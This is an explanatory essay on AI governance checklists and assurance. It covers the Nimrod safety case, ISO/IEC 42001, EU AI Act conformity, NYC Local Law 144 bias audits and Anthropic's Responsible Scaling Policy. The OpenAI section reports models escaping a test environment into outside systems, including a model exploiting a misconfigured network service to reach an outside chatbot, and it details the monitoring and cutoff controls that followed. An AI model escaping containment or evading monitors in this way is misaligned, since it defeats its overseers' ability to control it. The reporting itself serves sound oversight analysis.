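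Action rules also need evidence that the action works. Surgeons had good evidence for timely antibiotics long before anyone put them on a checklist. Some actions in AI governance have similar evidence, mostly those borrowed from computer security, such as requiring two people to approve access to a model's files. Most forms of red-teaming still lack such evidence.

### An argument: the Nimrod safety case

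A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked and touched a very hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed less than two years earlier.

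The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 for the British government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The Ministry of Defence had hired the manufacturer, BAE Systems, to write the safety case, and another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. According to the executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", so it had not shown that most of the hazards it listed were under control. Haddon-Cave also found that BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete.

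The ministry did little to challenge this. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts Haddon-Cave's criticism that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked intelligent questions. He also said the ministry had "outsourced its thinking". Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best chance to prevent the accident, because a careful analysis would have found the fire risk.

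Haddon-Cave called the work a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since it had flown for 30 years. They dug out old design documents to support that belief when they should have analysed the aircraft afresh. The flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed. If the chance of a catastrophic fire had been the same every year, 30 years without one would rule out only a yearly chance above about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The chance also probably changed as the aircraft aged and engineers modified them.

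In *Zen and safety cases*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety". The speech lists failings that include excessive length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that looked only at process. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but improve them. The review recommended making them shorter and easier to understand, having the people who run the equipment write them instead of outside contractors, and renaming them "Risk Cases" so that writers would start by looking for danger.

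MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the Nimrod in describing a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest.

*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* defends safety cases by explaining why Britain introduced them in its offshore oil industry. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that detailed rules alone would not have been enough. Wilkinson adds that rulemaking could never have kept up with changes in technology and would have stifled innovation, including new safety measures. On this account, safety cases gave companies more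 responsibility for managing their risks and supplemented the regulator's existing tools.

Britain's armed forces kept safety cases too. Ministry of Defence guidance says that written records of safety decisions help an organisation whose staff often change posts, and that such records leave room for engineering judgement. It also requires staff to assess each safety case they receive with a standard tool. This addresses the ministry's failure to examine the safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, provided that staff use the tool to think and not as another form to fill in.

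Wilkinson's history is a good argument against relying on detailed rules alone, but it doesn't measure how many accidents safety cases prevent. The Nimrod case doesn't either, because Haddon-Cave investigated the aircraft only after it crashed. But it does show that a reviewer could have rejected the safety argument without any special test, by reading the file and asking about the open hazards in it.

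*Probative Blindness* suggests a more general question for reviewers: would this safety work have revealed a problem if there had been one? If not, the work is worth nothing, as with a bias test. The title refers to safety work that gives people confidence out of proportion to what it tells them about real problems. A search through old documents for signs that the Nimrod was safe would probably have found some even if the aircraft was about to catch fire.

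### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary, management-based standard. It requires an organisation to set a policy for its AI work, decide who is responsible, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 possible controls, and the organisation must record which it uses and justify leaving out the others.

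A certificate means that an outside auditor examined a company's management system and found that it met the standard, within a stated scope that may be the whole company or a single department. It does not mean that any product is safe, accurate or fair, and the standard sets no minimum requirement for any of these. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers, forbids companies to put a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, because buyers might think the product itself had been certified.

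Suppose the hiring assistant in the example rejects too many older applicants. If the company never assessed that risk, an auditor should object. But if the company assessed it with a weak test, recorded a low risk and then followed its own procedure, it might well keep its certificate, which would be another case of means–ends decoupling.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about the supplier's organisation, so a customer whose purchasing form includes "Supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate" still needs to read the certificate's scope and ask for test results on the product. A company that only mentions the standard commits to less. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach, which doesn't mean that an auditor has checked anything.

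### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes all three kinds of demand on providers of high-risk systems. They must build in automatic logging, which is an action. Their systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is a result, although the Act sets no number. They must also run a risk management process and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, which requires an argument.

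Conformity assessment is how a provider establishes, before sale, that a high-risk system meets these requirements. For hiring software, the provider does the assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing procedure for those products.

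Much of the detail comes from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it doesn't. Providers don't have to follow the standards, but the presumption encourages them to. The people who draft the standards therefore largely decide what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice.

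Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself create this presumption. CEN and CENELEC drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the Act's quality management requirements, partly because the Act is concerned with harm to people, while ISO/IEC 42001 leaves organisations more freedom to set their own objectives.

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI inside regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. If a supplier advertises a hiring tool in late 2026 as compliant with the Act's high-risk requirements, it is describing its preparations, and a customer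 can ask which draft or standard it followed.

### OpenAI's safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models write safety cases, as companies in aviation and nuclear power already do. It suggested that safety cases could serve both developers' own governance and government regulation. Anthropic's Risk Reports are related documents.

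OpenAI moved towards safety cases after its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

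Several of the September guidelines address the failings that Haddon-Cave found. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the process. Someone from another team has to look for holes in the safety case, estimate the risk independently and write a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run. If a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument, the company has to start a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

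On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company now uses safety cases and reviews as a model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research, because it does not think training a model to behave well is yet enough to prevent harm. The article says the company depends more on the model's own behaviour once staff use it, because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. The company therefore has to make its safety argument again at that stage, even if the argument was sound for the contained model.

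An incident on 20 September shows the kind of claim a reviewer could test in such an argument. A model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before staff stopped it. The incident would have supported a safety case's claim that monitoring would detect an escape, but contradicted a claim that staff would stop it quickly.

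OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. Jobs now stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35-second figure could become a poor proxy because it is easy to check, and it excludes the time before anyone notices a problem, which was 15 minutes in September. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break through the barriers. This is better evidence than a description of the barriers because a successful attempt would expose a weakness.

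These procedures still depend on people who are willing to object. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI dismissed all three of them from its safety and alignment staff, and that communications about the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but if colleagues are afraid, dissent reports may become milder even though every safety case still has one attached. A reviewer could check how often a dissent report has changed or stopped a training run. Outside review would also help, because an outsider's job does not depend on the same managers.

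Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from safety assurance, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that work on frontier AI safety cases needs to rethink its foundations and learn more from industries with long experience of them. That experience includes the flawed safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. An AI developer can copy the format of a safety case in a few weeks, but the analysis behind it takes much longer, and a release date gives the developer a reason to cut that analysis short.

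## Deciding who is covered: New York City's audits of hiring software

Someone has to decide whether a checklist applies before anyone reviews compliance with it. If the regulated company decides this alone and tells nobody, it can avoid every requirement, and outsiders may never find out whether it was entitled to. New York City's Local Law 144, on bias audits of hiring software, shows how this happens. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, so researchers have had time to study its effects, while the EU's duties for hiring software have not yet started.

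### What Local Law 144 requires, and of whom

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores résumés. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the details. An employer may use a covered tool only if it meets three conditions:

- An independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year.
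- The employer has posted a summary of the results on its website.
- Applicants who live in the city have had at least ten business days' notice that the employer will use the tool.

The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* does not cover everyday software such as spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters. It covers other tools only if they "substantially" assist or replace human judgement. Under the department's rule, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

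Suppose two employers buy the same résumé scorer. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, a recruiter's rating 30% and a written test 30%, so the law covers it. The second gives the score and the recruiter's rating 35% each. Because the score does not outweigh the rating, this employer concludes that the law does not apply. If its recruiters never look at anyone with a low score, the score alone determines who is rejected at that stage, and the employer's conclusion is probably wrong. But the weights are in an internal policy, and only someone inside the company could compare them with what recruiters do.

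Employers can also avoid the law by using a tool before people apply. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says the law does not apply when software searches a résumé bank or picks people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. Software can therefore influence who applies without being audited.

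A narrow definition avoids the expense of auditing tools that hardly affect anybody's chances. The department changed its first draft "to ensure greater focus" after comments from employers, software vendors, advocacy groups and others.

### Null compliance

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices as a job-seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for 391 employers. After checking the findings and inviting employers to correct them, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

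It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the study does not support that. An employer with no audit report on its website may:

- use no covered tool
- never have heard of the law
- have decided that the law does not cover its tool
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be withholding it
- have sent its notices by email or post
- have put the documents where nobody can find them.

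Some of these are breaches and others are lawful. The researchers call it "null compliance" when an outsider finds no sign of compliance but cannot tell whether the employer had to comply.

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. If many companies have done the same, the law may be changing behaviour in a way that counting audit reports would not show.

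The students looked only four months after enforcement began, and only at employers that tend to hire university graduates. They did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send to applicants later. More reports were public by early November 2024, when Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could count 44, covering 116 bias audits. Neither count gives a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

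### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods,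 and the public posting. Their firm sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, but its figures match DLA Piper's.

The choice of companies matters more than the difference between one and 17. All 32 came from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Even a perfect review of those companies would have missed an employer that published no audit because it had wrongly decided the law didn't apply to it.

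The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find the others. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% went to the wrong place and never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Better call handling would help, but the main problem is that an applicant who gets no notice is unlikely to know that a tool exists. The department's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists a missing notice among the breaches people can report, yet the department asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type.

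In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because under null compliance it would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer review of bias audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. *Null Compliance* said the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that, in the Comptroller's view, the law allows proactive investigations and the department rarely conducts them.

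That response may no longer describe the department's plans. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner soon afterwards. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new Research and Analytics Division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Neither development changes who decides whether a tool is covered.

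For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working under the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. *Null Compliance* proposes a different definition that would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. It also recommends a central public collection of audit reports. One advantage of the existing exemption is that it may encourage employers to rely less on software, but they can also claim the exemption without doing so.

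A cheaper fix would keep the exemption but make employers claim it openly. An employer that uses hiring software but considers itself exempt would file a short signed statement naming the tool and explaining why it is exempt. A regulator could then check a random sample of these statements, and failing to file one would itself be a breach for any employer known to use such software. The EU AI Act similarly requires providers to document their reasons when they decide that a system on the Act's high-risk list is not high-risk.

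A law can also forbid the harm directly. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Employers there have less to gain from arguing about how much weight a score carried in a decision, although someone still has to detect the discrimination.

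### Calculating an impact ratio

The main figure in a New York bias audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. The department's rule includes a worked example for a tool that screens résumés:

1. Divide the number of people selected in a group by the number who applied. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, so their selection rate is 170 ÷ 390 = 43.6%.
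2. Find the group with the highest rate. Here it is white applicants, at 412 ÷ 797 = 51.7%.
3. Divide the first rate by the second. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7 = 0.84.

The auditor repeats this for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and uses the share of each group that scored above it.

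American regulators have long used an impact ratio of 0.8 as a rule of thumb, known as the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio does not prove discrimination, but it can prompt an investigation. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, and the department's questions and answers state that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". A second example in the department's rule, for a tool that scores "culture fit", includes an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure, keep using the tool and still comply with the law.

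Employers have a reason to hide a low impact ratio, because other laws against discrimination would still apply. *Null Compliance* found 386 impact ratios in published audits, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools, and perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client that a city penalty of up to $1,500 a day is a smaller risk than publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

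This is what one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, though it doesn't prove that they are. If they are, the published audits make the city's hiring software look fairer than it is.

Federal policy may be changing these incentives. A 2025 executive order put the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule under scrutiny. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* reports a Justice Department finding against the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law. If employers fear federal cases less, they may publish more low ratios or see less need for audits.

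The audit rules also let an auditor leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the department's résumé example, the 41 Native American applicants are 1.6% of the total, so an auditor could omit their ratio. Ratios for very small groups are unreliable, and the auditor must still publish the group's size and selection rate. But *Null Compliance* found that employers had omitted 20% of the ratios under this rule, mostly those of indigenous groups.

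### How pooled data hides a disparity

A single employer may have too few applicants for a useful audit, so an auditor may want to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. In this invented example, the tool selects group B less often than group A at both employers:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.67 |
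| Employer 2 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 38 of 120 (32%) | 62 of 120 (52%) | 1.63 |

In the pooled data, B has the higher selection rate. An auditor would give B an impact ratio of 1.00 and A a ratio of 0.61, and would report that the tool disadvantages A.

The reversal happens because most of group B applied to employer 1, which selects most of its applicants, while most of group A applied to employer 2, which rejects most of its applicants. B's pooled rate is therefore close to its 60% at employer 1, and A's is close to its 20% at employer 2. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The numbers here are small, but multiplying them all by ten wouldn't change any of the rates.

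New York's rules allow this kind of pooling. An employer may rely on an audit of several employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The data can come from employers hiring for different types of jobs. The rules don't require the auditor to show results for each employer separately, but the auditor may do so.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in real data. The researchers obtained about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. The ratio for every other group they studied was also above 0.8.

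They then examined each position separately, counting a disparity only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. By this standard, 10.6% of the positions with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and about 15%. Bana explains in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) that a model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, and the two effects would cancel out in the average.

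Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, and without the correction the figure for Black applicants would have been 17.6%. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the study probably missed some affected positions. The data show that a vendor can have acceptable ratios overall and poor ones in many of the jobs people apply for. They don't show that any New York employer misused a pooled audit, because they come from many countries and end in December 2022, before the city began enforcing Local Law 144.

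Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, and note that the city's guidance does not distinguish between this and pooling data across positions. An auditor could still pool data where a position has too few applicants. Their study, following federal guidance, included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

### Size thresholds as scope rules

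Laws on the most capable AI models must also define whom they cover, and three of them use thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California and New York also use revenue thresholds. GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide to state laws, lists New York's revenue threshold and gives January 2027 as the date the state's RAISE Act takes effect.

| Law | Training compute | Developer's annual revenue |
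|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | No threshold |
| California's SB 53, basic duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | No threshold |
| California's SB 53, full duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million |

A numerical threshold leaves less room for interpretation than "substantially assist". The EU AI Act also makes it risky for developers to stay silent, because they must notify the European Commission within two weeks if their model exceeds the threshold. A developer that thinks its model poses no systemic risk has to argue for that. A New York employer that considers itself exempt from Local Law 144 doesn't have to tell anyone.

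Compute is still only a proxy for what a model can do. It was a fairly good one while developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. The relationship has since weakened for several reasons:

- Training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model three years later with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the American lines.
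- A developer can train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, which passes on some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost.
- Many models now do better when they spend more computation on each answer. That computation happens after training, so it does not count.

DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, shows the size of the gap. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of active parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) and then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. A month later, the company released R1, built from V3 with relatively little further training. By DeepSeek's account, R1 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as o1, then one of OpenAI's best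 models.

DeepSeek did not need to game a threshold to get this result. But a developer whose next model would be just above a threshold has a reason to stop training early or shift effort to methods that do not count toward it.

Revenue indicates whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, and a revenue threshold spares small developers a burden that might stop them from competing. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company with billions from investors and no product could train a very capable model and have almost no revenue. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies together, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold simply by splitting itself up, but a company that has yet to sell anything would still fall below it.

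The argument for keeping a compute threshold is that a regulator can apply it early and cheaply. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, but a developer can estimate the training compute from the chips and time it has booked. Chip purchases and cloud bills leave records that a regulator can check. A threshold also lets the regulator exempt thousands of small developers without testing their models. The largest training runs still tend to produce models near the frontier.

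These are good reasons to use compute to decide which models to examine first, but much weaker reasons to treat a model below the threshold as safe. Further tests can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but nobody will test a dangerous model below it unless the law provides another way to cover it. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its test results and number of users. California relies on revising its definitions. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, and the legislature decides whether to act.

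## Setting danger thresholds: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Frontier safety frameworks base their thresholds on what a model can do, not on how much computation went into training it. Anthropic published the first of them, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

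In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to hold a model back if the safeguards were not ready. The company said the old design did not work, while critics said it had abandoned a promise that was about to become expensive. Anyone who maintains a checklist may face the same dispute, because people tend to call a requirement badly designed, sometimes correctly, once it gets in their way.

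### How an if-then commitment works

Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, it will have stated safeguards in place. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model with enough biological knowledge to help somebody make a dangerous weapon, which would call for stricter protection against misuse and theft. The developer can make this promise years before such a model exists and does not have to pay for the safeguards until it needs them.

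Keeping the promise takes four steps:

1. Staff test what the model can do.
2. They judge from the results whether it has crossed the threshold.
3. If it has, they compare the safeguards with the standard for that threshold.
4. If the safeguards fall short, the company holds the model back until they are ready.

The test result is a proxy for a model's capability, and the capability is a proxy for the harm that could follow. The policy has force because it requires Anthropic to strengthen safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, but that requirement also makes it burdensome for the company to conclude that a model has crossed one.

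Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail, and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public promise not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy always included an exemption, though many people took it as a promise to pause alone if necessary. In the first version, the exemption covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude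 that all the commitments were conditional in principle.

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after the first year and lists several shortfalls in the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic considered the risk from all of these shortfalls minimal, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not rush them. An auditor would find the three-day delay most easily, but the weak tests matter more because they can miss a dangerous ability.

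Under the policy in early 2026, a model would cross the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for its stronger models.

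### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later, on 24 February 2026. The table summarises the main changes.

| Change | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Dropped | The promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards |
| Dropped | The AI R&D-4 threshold and the affirmative case it required |
| Dropped | Safety levels set out two steps ahead of current models |
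| Turned into a recommendation for the whole industry | Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model |
| Kept | ASL-3 protections, whatever competitors do |
| Kept | A Responsible Scaling Officer, an anonymous reporting channel for staff, and a yearly outside check on procedures |
| Added | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals |
| Added | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and the riskier internal ones |
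| Added | Outside review of a Risk Report if a model is "highly capable" and the public version is heavily redacted |
| Added | A promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable |

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the overall danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Before the change, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors fell short. It now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

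Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains a limited commitment to delay development and deployment as needed. The commitment applies if the company has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such evidence is hard to get because developers seldom know what their rivals are training.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. The first April revision made explicit that the company was free to pause whenever it saw fit. The second gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

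### What worked, and the thresholds that did not

Anthropic counts its defences against weapons misuse as the policy's main success. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it built classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks and informing laws in California, New York and the EU.

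The thresholds worked less well, because staff often couldn't say whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high, since making a weapon also takes practical skill. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time a study like that ends, more powerful models are available.

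The threshold for automated AI research is no easier to judge. Under version 3.4, a developer's models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast for reasons that plausibly include automation. Twice as fast means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined annual gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and doubling the rate of progress would raise it to 9 × 9 = 81 times.

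Even with perfect records of its own progress, Anthropic would have to estimate how fast it would have moved without help from AI, which nobody can observe. It would also have to separate the effect of automation from the effects of hiring more people and buying more chips.

Other developers also rely on judgement, but they set their thresholds in different places. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs safeguards before release, while a "Critical" model could open up new routes and also needs safeguards during development. One sign of the Critical level in AI research is that, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Leaving aside differences in the baseline, if the pace of progress tripled, a company would pass Anthropic's threshold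 but remain well short of this one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets one threshold at progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but gives no number. Another is the ability to automate any of Google's AI research teams at roughly comparable cost.

People still have to agree on what to count when a threshold is numerical, even though the number makes it look more exact. OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, much as Anthropic's policy had done since October 2024.

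### Karnofsky's argument against costly thresholds

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, and in 2023 he had worked with METR, an independent evaluation group, on the original idea of such policies. He is defending his own work and also criticising a design he helped to promote. His argument starts with the higher thresholds, which staff understood to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky believes no developer could achieve this within the next few years without pausing, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause.

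Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky thinks the public would have gained little, because competitors would have carried on. Since the evidence was ambiguous, there was enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were nearly strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but says he felt the pressure.

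A simple calculation shows how cost can affect an honest judgement. Suppose staff think there is a probability *p* that a model has crossed the threshold. A false alarm would cost the company *C*, and failing to declare a real crossing would cost it *M*. Declaring has the lower expected cost only when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *M*)

If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed crossing, the company should wait until it is 90% sure of a crossing. If the two errors are equally bad, 50% is enough. When a test is decisive, *p* is close to 0 or 1 and the relative harms hardly matter, but when the evidence is ambiguous they can determine the answer.

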